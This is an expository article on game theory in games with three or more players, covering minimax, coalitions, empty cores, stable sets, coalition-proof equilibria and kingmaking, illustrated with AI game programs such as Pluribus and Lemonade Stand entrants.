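# Coalitions and Kingmaking in Multiplayer Games Played by AI

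## Why a perfect strategy is safe against one opponent and not against two

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. Its oldest and most complete results concern two players with exactly opposed interests. Most of the famous computer victories over people also came in games of this kind, such as checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker. In games with three or more players, two players can form a coalition by choosing their moves jointly at another's expense. A player who can no longer win may still be able to decide which of the others does, which board-game players call kingmaking.

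Neither can happen with two players. According to Colman's *Multi-person cooperative games*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel was apparently the first to point out the reason, which is that a group needs at least three members for a majority to outvote one of them.

AI researchers came to multiplayer games late. The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, other programs have since learned the seven-player board game Diplomacy, and researchers now have language models play each other in games of alliance and betrayal. A wider question behind this work is whether several AI systems of equal ability would hold each other in check the way two equal chess engines do. Some very small games played with coins show why we cannot assume that they would.

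### The terms

In game theory, a game has a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff rule that assigns each player a number for every combination of actions. A strategy is a plan for what to do in each possible situation. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities, such as showing heads half the time and tails half the time. When chance is involved, winning or losing means doing so on average over many rounds.

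A game is zero-sum if the players' gains and losses always add up to zero. A game in which the players divide a fixed pot is equivalent, because subtracting an equal share of the pot from each player's payoff makes the total zero without changing any player's preferences between moves.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one. The definition does not cover two players who change their strategies together.

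The guaranteed value of a game to a player is the most that player can secure on average whatever the others do, even if they act together. It is the most a mixed strategy could earn on average if the player had to publish it in advance and the others then did their worst. The others would know the strategy's probabilities but not the outcomes of its random choices. An equilibrium, by contrast, describes how all the players might settle into a set of strategies.

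### Two players: the minimax theorem

In a two-player zero-sum game these two ideas lead to the same place. John von Neumann proved this in 1928 as the minimax theorem, and Forgó (2004) lists it among his main contributions as the first proof that such games have an equilibrium. Write U(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when it uses mixed strategy x and its opponent uses y. The opponent receives −U(x, y). Then

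max over x of [ min over y of U(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of U(x, y) ].

On the left side, the first player publishes x and the opponent responds with the most damaging y, so this side is the first player's guaranteed value. On the right side, the opponent publishes first. Publishing first is often a disadvantage with unmixed strategies, since a player who announces "rock" in rock-paper-scissors loses to paper. Mixed strategies remove this disadvantage, so both sides equal one number v, the value of the game. The first player can secure v and the second can secure −v.

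Matching pennies illustrates the theorem. Two players each show a coin. If the faces match, the first player wins 1 from the second, and if they differ, the first player pays the second 1. If the first player shows heads with probability p, it averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against an opponent who shows heads and 1 − 2p against one who shows tails. One of these averages is negative unless p is one half, in which case both are zero. The first player's guaranteed value is therefore 0, which it secures by tossing a fair coin. The same calculation gives 0 for the second player.

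When two perfect players meet, each can keep its average at zero or above, and the two averages must add up to zero, so both players get exactly zero. This is true however they came by their strategies and whatever they believe about each other. Some games favour one side by their rules, as chess favours White. In those games the players break even by alternating sides, a condition that Brown and Sandholm (2019), the builders of Pluribus, include in their statement of the guarantee.

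Such safety does not maximise winnings. A player who mixes rock, paper and scissors evenly breaks even on average, even against somebody who always plays rock. In more complicated games, Brown and Sandholm point out, even drawing against an equilibrium strategy may be difficult, and an opponent who chooses bad actions loses to it in the long run. They report that the makers of every superhuman program then known for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker had tried to approximate an equilibrium rather than find and exploit the opponent's weaknesses.

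There is another property of two-player zero-sum games that matters just as much once a third player sits down. A game may have several equilibria, and in principle each player might prepare for a different one. With two players this does no harm. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) contains the short proof that all equilibria of such a game pay the same. Take two equilibria, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and let f be the amount that the second player pays to the first. Because no one gains by changing alone,

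f(x₁, y₁) ≥ f(x₂, y₁) ≥ f(x₂, y₂) ≥ f(x₁, y₂) ≥ f(x₁, y₁).

The first step holds because the first player, at the first equilibrium, cannot gain by switching to x₂. The second holds because the second player, at the second equilibrium, cannot gain by switching to y₁. The remaining two steps repeat the argument with the equilibria exchanged. The chain ends where it began, so all four numbers are equal, and the crossed pair (x₁, y₂) is therefore an equilibrium too. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable. Two players can each compute any equilibrium and play their own strategy from it without coordinating, and the two strategies will still form an equilibrium.

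Self-play relies on this property. A program trains by playing against copies of itself, without needing human games to imitate. If the training leads to an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, the resulting strategy is safe whichever equilibrium it is, even against an opponent that plays nothing like the copies.

### Three players: the odd one out

Add a player to matching pennies. Three players each show heads or tails. If all three faces agree, nobody pays. Otherwise one player is alone with its face, and that odd player pays 1 to each of the others. Seen from one player's seat, which we can call Carol's, the payoffs are these:

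| The other two show | Carol shows heads | Carol shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| both heads | 0 | −2 |
| both tails | −2 | 0 |
| one of each | +1 | +1 |

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used an early version of this game, a three-player majority vote, in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* to illustrate how three-player games differ from two-player games, as Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Securing Equal Share*. The version in that paper is the odd-one-out game with every payoff halved.

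Suppose all three players toss fair coins independently. Whatever Carol shows, the other two both show the opposite face a quarter of the time, and she loses 2. They differ from each other half the time, and she wins 1. Her average is −2 × ¼ + 1 × ½ = 0. Heads and tails do equally well for her, so she can't gain by abandoning her coin, and neither can the others. Independent tossing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, worth 0 to each player, and it looks just like the solution of matching pennies.

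Suppose the other two players, Alice and Bob, toss one coin before each round, where Carol can't see it, and both show the result. They always match, so Carol is the odd one out whenever her choice differs from theirs. Because she can't see the coin, this happens half the time whether she shows heads, shows tails or chooses at random. She averages −2 × ½ = −1 per round. Alice and Bob each receive 1 in half the rounds, so each averages +0.5. Carol can't improve her average even if she knows about the arrangement. Anyone who studied only Alice's choices, or only Bob's, would see heads and tails chosen at random with equal probability, which is the equilibrium strategy.

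If Carol tosses a fair coin, she loses at most 1 on average. When the other two match, she loses 1 on average, and when they differ, she gains 1. No other strategy guarantees her more, because if she favours one face, two opponents who always show the other make her the odd one out more than half the time. The best average result she can guarantee is therefore −1, even though the game is fair and its symmetric equilibrium is worth 0.

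The minimax theorem still applies if Alice and Bob are treated as one player against Carol, and this two-sided game has a value of −1 for her and +1 for the pair. But any two of the three players could form the pair, so each can guarantee only −1 alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, the guaranteed values are v and −v, which add up to zero and leave nothing more to compete for. Here the guaranteed values add up to −3, while the payoffs add up to 0. The players can gain or lose the difference of 3 depending on which coalition forms, and no player can secure any of it by choosing a strategy independently.

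Suppose Alice and Bob have no shared coin and choose their faces independently, with whatever probabilities they like. A little algebra shows that if Carol knows those probabilities, she always has a reply that averages 0 or better. If both always show heads, for example, she shows heads too. Her guaranteed value is still −1, because she has to commit herself before she knows the probabilities, but with patience she could learn them and stop losing. Against the shared coin she can learn nothing useful, so in this game common, secret randomness is worth 1 per round to the pair.

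Ge and colleagues prove that in some other symmetric zero-sum games, opponents can hold a player below an equal share without secretly coordinating. This can happen when the opponents use fixed but different strategies, even if they randomise independently and the player knows those strategies exactly.

The same weakness appears outside coin games. Guts is a gambling game in which each player looks at their hand and decides whether to stay in or drop out. *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) shows that a continuous version of the game has a symmetric equilibrium for any number of players. In this equilibrium, all players stay in with hands above the same threshold, and each has an expected payoff of zero. With three or more players, a coalition of all but one can profit by deviating from the equilibrium together.

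In a two-player game without chance or hidden information, in which somebody must win, one of the players can always force a win. Loeb (1996), in *Stable Winning Coalitions*, shows that adding a third player can remove this guarantee, even in a small game with no chance or hidden information. In nim, players take turns removing stones from one pile at a time, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With three players, one pile of one stone and one pile of two, no player can force a win alone.

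### Equilibria that do not fit together

A perfect player can lose even without a coalition. The odd-one-out game also has equilibria in which nobody tosses coins. "Everyone shows heads" is one, since whoever deviates pays 2, and "everyone shows tails" is another. Each is a convention that works only if the other players follow it too. If Carol has prepared to show heads while Alice and Bob have independently prepared to show tails, she loses 2 in every round. All three are playing exact equilibrium strategies, but Carol's belongs to a different equilibrium from Alice's and Bob's. With two players this mismatch was harmless because equilibrium strategies were interchangeable, but with three they no longer are.

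Martin Zinkevich invented a game built around this difficulty. In the Lemonade Stand game, three players each choose one of twelve spots around an island, arranged like the hours on a clock. Customers go to the nearest stand. Each player earns the distance to the next stand clockwise plus the distance to the next stand anticlockwise, so stands at 3, 6 and 10 o'clock earn 8, 7 and 9. Two stands on the same spot earn 6 each and leave 12 to the third, and three on the same spot earn 8 each. The total is always 24, so an equal share is 8. The players choose simultaneously, without communicating, for a hundred rounds.

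In one natural equilibrium, the stands are spaced evenly, four hours apart. There are four such arrangements on the clock face and infinitely many on a continuous ring, which is the version Brown and Sandholm use. Suppose Alice prepares for 12, 4, 8 and takes 12 o'clock, Bob prepares for 1, 5, 9 and takes 1 o'clock, and Candy prepares for 3, 7, 11 and takes 11 o'clock. Each has computed a correct equilibrium and kept to it, but Alice has a neighbour on either side and earns only 2, while Bob and Candy earn 11 each. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, uses the same game to illustrate its statement that a player can lose with an exact Nash equilibrium strategy in a game with more than two players.

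The game also has many equilibria besides the even spread. Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games*, work out the case where two stands face each other across the island. The third then earns 6 wherever it goes, so it has no reason to move, and the two facing stands share the other 18. With stands at 12 and 6 o'clock and the third at 3, the payoffs are 9, 9 and 6; with the third at 1, they are 7, 11 and 6. Both are equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but here a player's payoff can depend heavily on which equilibrium is reached.

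A player in this game can guarantee an average of at least 6 against any pair by choosing among the twelve spots uniformly at random. No strategy can guarantee more, because two stands opposite each other can hold the third to 6. The three players' guarantees add up to 18 of the 24 available, and how the remaining 6 is divided depends on which players end up opposite each other.

Zinkevich and two colleagues ran competitions in 2009 and 2010, each with nine teams from universities and companies. In *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition*, Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder (2011) explain that computing an equilibrium was no help, so entrants had to choose among equilibria and "convince" others to play theirs. In preliminary trials, a program that never moved from its spot beat a variety of sophisticated ones, because a stand that stays put is easy for another player to set up opposite. If three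 players choose spots at random, two of them end up opposite each other in about 23 per cent of rounds. In the competitions, two programs did so in 67.6 per cent of rounds in 2009 and 96.7 per cent in 2010, although the programs could not send messages and their designers had no agreement.

Two players could also squeeze the third between them, but the entrants mostly didn't. If Candy stays at 2 o'clock, Alice and Bob can take 1 and 3 and leave her with a score of 2, far below her guaranteed value. This works only because she is predictable. Random play would push somebody's score below 6 in 41.7 per cent of rounds, but this happened in 14.8 per cent of rounds in one competition and 1.6 per cent in a later one. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that attempting the squeeze may not have been worth giving up a partnership.

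Munoz de Cote and his colleagues later ran the 2009 entries again with a program of their own, TeamUP. It classifies each opponent as staying put, following another player, or doing neither, and then plans how to get one of them to choose the spot opposite its own. TeamUP came first with an average of 8.58 per round. An entry that chose its spots at random came last of the nine with 6.96, even though random choice is the safe strategy that secures the guaranteed value. Nine programs are a small sample, and their designers had all studied the rules carefully, but the ordering fits the arithmetic, since partners gain at the expense of a player who stays out of every partnership.

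### What self-play learns when there are several conventions

Training a program by self-play against copies of itself finds a strategy that works among copies. In the odd-one-out game, this may be "always heads" or "always tails", and either is perfectly safe as long as all the players are copies. If the program then meets two opponents who follow the other convention, it can avoid a loss only by switching to theirs, and training that made no reference to those opponents can't show which convention they follow.

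Ge and colleagues tested this with opponents who chose one side 49 per cent of the time and the other 51 per cent. The better reply is to choose the more popular side. They ran three training recipes modelled on well-known multiplayer programs: self-play from scratch, self-play that starts from an imitation of the opponents, and the second recipe with a penalty for drifting away from the imitation. In 100 runs of each version, training ended on the wrong side between 42 and 52 per cent of the time. A simple learning rule called Hedge, which shifts weight towards the choices that have scored best against the actual opponents, reached the right side every time.

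The stakes in that test were only about a hundredth of a point per round. A second game, designed to make the loss large, has 30 players and three actions, A, B and C. Action C is the worst choice when more than a fifth of the players choose A and the best choice otherwise. Copies of a program that train together all drift to C, which is an equilibrium. Against a fixed population in which two players in five chose A, the self-play programs lost 12.67 per round, while Hedge gained 1. Both games were built to make self-play fail, and the tests left out the search that the real programs add during play. The tests show that self-play can fail with several players, but they don't measure how often it fails in games people care about. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that such toy games are easy to build, but reply that self-play has done reasonably well in some real games.

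Ge and colleagues find that, in the worst case, a player can secure its equal share only if all its opponents use the same strategy and do not change it faster than the player can follow. When both conditions hold, even crude methods work. For example, a player that copies what one opponent did in the previous round is in effect using the opponents' strategy, so by symmetry it earns about what they earn. Without these conditions, no fixed strategy guarantees an equal share.

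A common situation comes close to meeting that condition. When a large population of players meets at random tables, a newcomer scores almost the same as it would against opponents who all play the population's average strategy. The difference is at most 2(n − 2)²/N for n players at a table and N in the population, with payoffs on a scale from −1 to 1. At six-player tables drawn from 10,000 people, this comes to 0.0032. Random seating in such a large group gives two particular players little chance to find each other. The bound gives no useful guarantee when the same three players meet repeatedly.

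### The passive third player

With more than two players, zero-sum games are no longer a simple special case, as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed. Any two-player game whose payoffs do not add up to zero becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices to make and whose payoff brings the total to zero.

Suppose two friends want to spend an evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a football match. Each gets 2 for attending its own favourite event together, 1 for attending the other's favourite together, and 0 if they go separate ways. Now add a passive third player who gets −3 when the friends meet and 0 when they don't, so that the payoffs always sum to zero. The third player doesn't affect the friends' incentives, so the new game has the same equilibria as the old one. These include "both at the concert" and "both at the match", which give the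 friends different payoffs, and there is still a risk that each friend aims for a different one and they miss each other. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) concludes that three-player zero-sum games are "not special", because the zero-sum property that makes two-player games well behaved no longer constrains the game when there are three players.

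In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever helps one player hurts the other. With three players, "zero-sum" means only that any group's gains are matched by losses among the others. Two of the players may share many interests, including an interest in the third one's losses. In the odd-one-out game, Carol chooses a face like everyone else, but her choice makes no difference against the shared coin.

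The same construction explains why equilibria become hard to compute. Known algorithms solve two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. Nobody knows such an algorithm for two-player games in general. A fast algorithm for three-player zero-sum games would provide one, because adding a passive third player turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. Brown and Sandholm note that three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as two-player games in general.

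Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium, to a good approximation, is PPAD-complete. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it for three players in 2005 and soon afterwards for two. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution certainly exists and the difficulty is finding it, and a PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. One problem in the class is to find where a walk ends in an enormous building in which every room has at most one door in and one door out. You start in a room that has only a door out. You can never return to a room you have visited, and the number of rooms is finite, so the walk must end somewhere. But the building may have more rooms than anyone could walk through, and no one knows a shortcut that works for every building. A fast method for finding equilibria would provide such a shortcut. Most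 experts doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved that it does not.

Finding an equilibrium is hard in the worst case, though particular games may be easier. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that for more than two players, the best algorithm guaranteed to find an equilibrium could handle only games with a few strategies per player. Computers can find a different kind of solution, a correlated equilibrium, in polynomial time. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a joint plan at random and tells each player privately what to do, and no player gains by disobeying. But a game may again have many such equilibria with different payoffs, and Ge and colleagues stress that they don't protect a player whose opponents follow a different plan or none.

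More computing power would therefore solve only part of the problem. The odd-one-out game has just two actions per player, and anyone can work out its equilibria by hand, but Carol can know them all and still lose 1 per round to two opponents who share a coin.

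## Coalitions and why none of them is stable

In the odd-one-out game, no strategy protects Carol from Alice and Bob's shared coin, but she can still talk to Bob. The rules give him no reason to prefer Alice as a partner. How long the pair lasts depends on what Carol can offer Bob and what he would lose by changing sides.

### Ways of acting together

A coalition is any set of players who choose their moves jointly, whatever holds them together. An alliance is a coalition that rests on promises its members are free to break. *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (Forgó, 2004) illustrates a binding agreement with two parliamentary parties that sign an agreement on how to vote, but real parties can usually break such an agreement if they accept the consequences. Suppose a party has promised to support a tax it dislikes, and breaking the promise would trigger an election it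 would lose. The promise is then binding in practice. If the opinion polls later turn in the party's favour, it can gain by breaking the promise, so the coalition is now only an alliance, even though the agreement hasn't changed.

Collusion is a coalition that its members conceal or that the rules forbid. A pact can be both an alliance and collusion, because "alliance" refers to what happens when someone breaks a promise, while "collusion" refers to who knows about the pact and whether it is allowed. In Diplomacy, where players may negotiate in private, two players can agree to attack a third while pretending to be at war with each other. The rules allow this and experienced players expect it, but it is still collusion under this definition because the victim doesn't know about the pact. The same kind of secret pact in poker would also be cheating, because the rules forbid it.

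Players can also coordinate without any agreement, as the Lemonade Stand programs did when they settled on opposite sides of the island. Poker tournaments are a harder case because someone who sees only the bets can't tell whether the players agreed to cooperate. When one player has bet all their chips, two others still in the hand often stop betting against each other. Both then stay in to the end, and the first player has two hands to beat instead of one. Everybody understands the reason, so nobody needs to suggest it. If one of them suggests it aloud, tournament officials treat it as collusion, even though the cards and the bets may be the same.

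A coalition's strength also depends on whether its members can coordinate during play or only beforehand. *Asynchronous Coalition in Multi-Player Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*, by Dichter and Jiang, studies partners who agree on their mixed strategies in advance but must then randomise separately. In one example, a three-player version of rock-paper-scissors, a player whose choice differs from two matching ones loses 1 to each of the others. If the third player has to commit to a mixed strategy first, that player can guarantee only −4/3 per round. If the partners have to commit first, the third player knows their probabilities and can always average at least 0. With a secret shared die, the partners could hold the third player to an average of −4/3 even when they commit first. The secret coin gives partners the same kind of advantage in the odd-one-out game.

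Dichter and Jiang found the same kind of gap in three-player Guts, but there the player who commits first loses less than 0.01 per round. They used a computer search, which is weaker evidence than a proof. Still, the two results suggest that the damage a coalition can do varies greatly from game to game.

### What each group can secure

Von Neumann and Morgenstern described coalitions with a characteristic function. It assigns to each group S of players a number v(S), the most the group can secure in total when its members cooperate fully, whatever the others do. The members may divide this total as they like, which assumes that they can hand winnings to each other after the game. In the odd-one-out game the function has only three different values:

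- v = −1 for any single player
- v = +1 for any pair
- v = 0 for all three together.

For a single player, v is the value that player can guarantee, and for a pair it is the amount the third player loses. Two players who join raise their combined guarantee from −2 to +1. Adding the third player gains the group nothing, because the pair's +1 and the third player's −1 already add up to 0, so players can profit only by leaving someone out.

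The core is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by acting on its own. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, credits Donald Gillies with the first explicit definition and describes the core as the outcomes from which there is no tendency to move away. Let a, b and c be the amounts that Alice, Bob and Carol receive. For the division to be in the core, each pair must have at least the 1 that it could take by itself:

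a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1 and a + c ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3.

But a + b + c = 0, so no such division exists and the core is empty.

The same problem arises in every zero-sum game in which the players' individual guarantees add up to less than zero. Everyone else, acting together, can hold Carol to her guaranteed value and keep the rest. A division in the core would therefore have to give her, and likewise every other player, exactly their guaranteed value, but those shares would not add up to the total. In the Lemonade Stand game, for example, each of the three players would have to receive exactly 6 points, which accounts for only 18 of the 24 available.

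A three-player game can have a nonempty core if cooperation among all three creates extra value. Suppose an outsider pays the players a joint bonus for each round in which all three keep a common agreement. With a bonus of 1.5, each player can take 0.5. Every pair then already has 1, which is the most it could get alone. With a smaller bonus, the core is still empty.

### The bidding

An empty core means that some group can always improve on the current arrangement. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed that Alice gets 0.6 and Bob 0.4, and the players then start to make each other offers:

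| Agreement | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob are partners | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Carol offers Bob 0.6 to join her | −1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Alice offers Carol 0.6 to join her | 0.4 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Bob offers Alice 0.6 to join him | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1 |

Each offer benefits both the player who makes it and the player who accepts it. After three offers, the players are back where they started. An even split is no more stable, because Carol can still offer Bob 0.6.

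Carol could offer Bob much more. Alone she gets −1, so she gains from any offer below 2. But Bob would be unwise to count on such an offer, because the partner who demands the most is the easiest to replace. If he accepts 1.5, Carol keeps −0.5 and Alice gets −1, so those two can do better by leaving him out and sharing the 1 that any pair can win.

Carol's best offer also determines how large a penalty is needed to hold Bob to his promise. If Bob earns 0.5 with Alice and Carol can offer him up to 2, only a penalty of at least 1.5 per round is sure to keep him from switching. That is three times what he earns with Alice. The game itself imposes no such penalty, though a contract could.

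If the players cannot hand winnings to each other, the members of any pair with a shared coin average 0.5 each, so Bob gains nothing by leaving Alice to form the same kind of pair with Carol. He can gain, at least for one round, by betraying Alice while they are still paired. The pair is unbeatable from outside only while the coin stays secret, and Bob knows how it fell. If he tells Carol, both of them can show the opposite face from Alice's, and Alice, as the odd one out, pays each of them 1. Alice will know afterward that Bob betrayed her, because partners who follow the same coin never show different faces.

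### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that the core of such games is empty and looked for another kind of stability. One division dominates another if every member of some group of players gets more from it and the group is strong enough to secure that much by itself. A stable set is a collection of divisions in which none dominates another, and every division outside the collection is dominated by at least one inside it.

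In the odd-one-out game, these three divisions form a stable set:

(½, ½, −1), (½, −1, ½) and (−1, ½, ½).

In each of the three divisions, two players get ½ and the third gets −1. None of the three dominates another, because moving from one to another benefits only one player, and a single player cannot secure ½ alone. In any other division where everyone gets at least −1 and the total is 0, at least two players get less than ½. If two had ½ or more, the third would have to get −1, and the division would be one of the three. The two players with less than ½ can both do better by forming a pair and taking ½ each.

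A better offer can break up any of the three divisions. Carol can break up (½, ½, −1) by giving Bob 0.6 and keeping 0.4. But the resulting division, (−1, 0.6, 0.4), is outside the set, and Alice can break it up by offering Carol an even split, which is in the set. Bob may therefore turn down the extra 0.1 if he foresees that he would be left out next.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as a standard of behaviour in a society. Under this standard, we should expect two players to form a coalition and gain ½ each while the third loses 1. Forgó explains that bargaining ability, outside forces or chance determines which two, so a player cannot use the standard alone to predict whether they will gain ½ or lose 1.

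Even the equal split depends on the standard, because the same game has other stable sets, which von Neumann and Morgenstern called discriminatory. These fix one player's result at some amount c, anywhere from −1 up to just below ½, and let the other two divide the rest in every possible way. If Carol is the player with the fixed result and c = −1, she always loses, and Alice and Bob may split their winnings unequally. If c = 0, she breaks even, and Alice and Bob compete for what they can take from each other. A custom that singles out one player can be as stable as one that treats all three alike, even though the game's payoffs are symmetric.

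Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that three-player games of this type always have a stable set, but they did not prove it for larger games. In 1968 William Lucas constructed a ten-player game with no stable set. Olga Bondareva and her colleagues proved in 1979 that every four-player game has one, and according to Forgó the cases from five to nine players were still open in 2004. Nobody had settled the question for zero-sum games in general either. Some games have neither a stable set nor a core, as the title of *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* indicates.

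### Equilibria that allow for joint deviations

The characteristic function leaves out the moves of the game and assumes that partners keep their agreements. Another approach extends the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, to groups. Robert Aumann proposed the first such extension, the strong equilibrium, in 1959. In a strong equilibrium, no coalition of any size can change its strategies together so that all its members gain. A three-player game must be checked against seven coalitions, counting single players and the whole group, and a seven-player game against 127. Many games have no strong equilibrium.

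Strong equilibrium can fail to exist even with two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but it is not strong, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. But cooperation would not last, since each player could then gain by defecting. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, conclude that the requirement is too strict, because it rules out an agreement even when the joint deviation from it would immediately collapse.

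*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) considers players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Any agreement between them must therefore be self-enforcing, and so should any plan to deviate from it. A coalition's deviation counts only if no smaller group within the coalition would gain by a further self-enforcing deviation. An equilibrium that survives every such deviation is coalition-proof, as mutual defection is in the prisoner's dilemma.

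The odd-one-out game has no coalition-proof equilibrium, because in every Nash equilibrium two players can gain by agreeing on a plan that neither wants to break alone. When the players randomise independently, each has a reply that averages at least 0, so every Nash equilibrium pays everyone exactly 0. Suppose Carol shows heads no more than half the time in such an equilibrium. Alice and Bob can then agree to always show heads, and each earns an average of at least 0.5. If Alice alone switches to tails, she loses 2 whenever Carol shows heads and still gets 1 whenever Carol shows tails, so she has no reason to switch. The same is true of Bob. If Carol favours heads, the same argument works with tails.

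Players who can talk may be able to coordinate their strategies instead of choosing them independently. Moreno and Wooders give the example of two firms that must each decide whether to enter a market with room for only one. If both enter at random, each expects to lose 0.5. If they first announce their intentions, and follow the announcements whenever only one firm has said that it will enter, the expected loss falls to 0.3125. The announcements are not binding, but they work because neither firm wants to depart from the plan after hearing them. Moreno and Wooders therefore extend coalition-proofness to agreements that use shared randomness.

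Their main example has three players, and the rules make two of them partners. If all three coins match, the partners win 1 each from the third player, and otherwise they lose 1 each. If the partners toss independent fair coins, each loses 0.5 on average, and they can gain by deviating together from any Nash equilibrium. If they instead share a coin toss that the third player can't see, both break even, and no player or group can then do better. The third player can't lure one of the partners away, because the rules always give the two of them the same payoff.

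In the odd-one-out game, a shared coin doesn't make any agreement stable. An agreement has to give at least two players 0.5 or more, because two players with less could leave and get 0.5 each by matching. The third player must then get −1, which requires the other two to match every time. But either of them can share the coin's secret with the third player, and those two would then each earn 1, the highest payoff in the game.

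Coalitions can be unstable even when the payoffs do not add up to zero. Moreno and Wooders examine a game in which three players can earn at most 5 between them and cannot make side payments. The player with the lowest payoff can always find a partner to change strategies with, so that the partner gets 3 and the player gets 2. The pair has no reason to deviate further by itself, so the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium, even with shared randomness.

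Coalition-proofness is, if anything, a lenient test of whether a pair will last. It covers whether the deviating players would betray each other, but not offers an outsider might make to one of them. In the bidding between Alice, Bob and Carol, the outsider broke up every pair.

### Which coalitions can force a win

Many games have one winner and nothing to divide. For those without chance, hidden information or simultaneous moves, Loeb proposes classifying them by which coalitions can force a win for one of their members. However the players are split into two camps, treating each camp as a single player gives a two-player game in which one side can always force a win. Exactly one of the two camps is therefore a winning coalition.

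With three players there are only four types of game. In three of them, one particular player can force a win alone. In the fourth, nobody can, and any two players can together keep the third from winning. With four players there are twelve types:

- In four types, one player can force a win alone.
- In four types, one player is a spectator, and any two of the other three form a winning coalition.
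- In the remaining four, one strong player needs only a single ally, and the other three must all unite to stop that player.

The number of types reaches 81 with five players and 1,422,564 with seven.

Loeb also asks how often each type would arise if somebody built a game at random. Take three players and a game in which every position offers two moves. The program that builds the game chooses at random who moves at each position and who wins at each end point. Let a be the probability that Alice can force a win in a game of a given length. In a game one move longer, she moves first with probability ⅓ and needs a forced win after at least one of the two moves, which has probability 2a − a². Otherwise an opponent moves first, and she needs a forced win after both, which has probability a². Her new probability is therefore

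⅓(2a − a²) + ⅔a² = a(⅔ + a/3).

Since a starts at ⅓ and never rises, each additional move multiplies it by at most 7/9. After twenty moves, the chance that any of the three players can force a win is below 1 per cent. In long random games with any odd number of players, the winning coalitions are almost certainly just the majorities. Loeb warns that the exact probabilities depend on the model and give no information about a particular game. The calculation still suggests that a forced win for one player is the exception, although real games are not random trees.

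Only one member of a winning coalition in such a game can win, a problem the odd-one-out pair does not have. Loeb calls a coalition stable if it can guarantee that one of its members wins, every member has a chance of being the winner, and no smaller coalition within it is stable. Three-player nim with one pile of one stone and one pile of two shows the difference between a winning coalition and a stable one. The first player cannot win but can help the second player win, so the two form a winning coalition, although the first player gains nothing from it. Only the second and third players form a stable coalition, since one of them will win whatever the first player does.

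Every game has at least one stable coalition in this sense, but a player may belong to several. In long random three-player games, the probability is 9/23 that only one pair is stable, 6/23 that two pairs are, and 8/23 that all three are. Any two stable coalitions share a member, who may eventually have to choose between them. So the partners are settled in some winner-take-all games, but in more than half of Loeb's random games the same uncertainty about partners remains.

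### Whether equal skill cancels out

Two equal chess engines break even over many games, and it is natural to expect the same of three or more equal players. "Breaking even" can refer to what players expect before they start, what they can guarantee themselves, or the results they get. In a fair two-player zero-sum game, perfect play brings all three to zero over many rounds.

Three players can still have equal expectations. If each pair in the odd-one-out game is equally likely to form, every player has a two-in-three chance of averaging 0.5 and a one-in-three chance of averaging −1, so their expectation is 0. The expectations become unequal when some pairs are more likely than others. Suppose Alice and Bob find it slightly easier to understand each other, so they become partners 60 per cent of the time and each of the other pairs forms 20 per cent of the time. Carol's expectation falls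 to −0.4 per round and the other two expect 0.2 each, even though all three are equally skilled.

The order of moves can also matter. Loeb calculates each player's chance of winning a three-player game when players choose at random between moves they have no reason to rank. The chance depends on the game and the seat, and may be ½, ⅜ or ¼, for example. It can be arbitrarily close to ⅓ but never equals it. Rotating the seats evens out this advantage, as it does in chess, but does not change who prefers whom as a partner.

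Three equal players also have equal guaranteed values. In the odd-one-out game, each player's guaranteed value is −1, so no player is protected, and better play cannot raise that value.

Three equally good players can end with very different totals depending on how often they change partners. In a thousand rounds of two-player matching pennies between perfect players, each total will usually end within about 60 points of zero. If Alice and Bob share a coin for a thousand rounds of the odd-one-out game, Carol will end about 1,000 points down, give or take 60, and Alice and Bob will each end about 500 up. If a new pair forms at random before every round, all three totals will usually end within about 60 points of zero.

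## Kingmaking by players who cannot win

Alice, Bob and Carol could each gain from a partnership, so the others could compete for each one's support. A kingmaker can no longer win and often has nothing left to gain, but still decides which of the other players wins.

In three-player nim with piles of one and two stones, the first player is a kingmaker. If they take the single stone, the second player can take the other two and win. If they take one stone from the larger pile, two single stones remain, and the third player takes the last one and wins. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that kingmaking can also arise in wargames with more than two sides, and that negotiation can then become vital to winning.

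### Three gladiators

Three gladiators have strengths 3, 4 and 5. The gladiator whose turn it is must choose an opponent and fight. The weaker of the two dies, and the stronger loses as much strength as the dead gladiator had. The last one alive wins.

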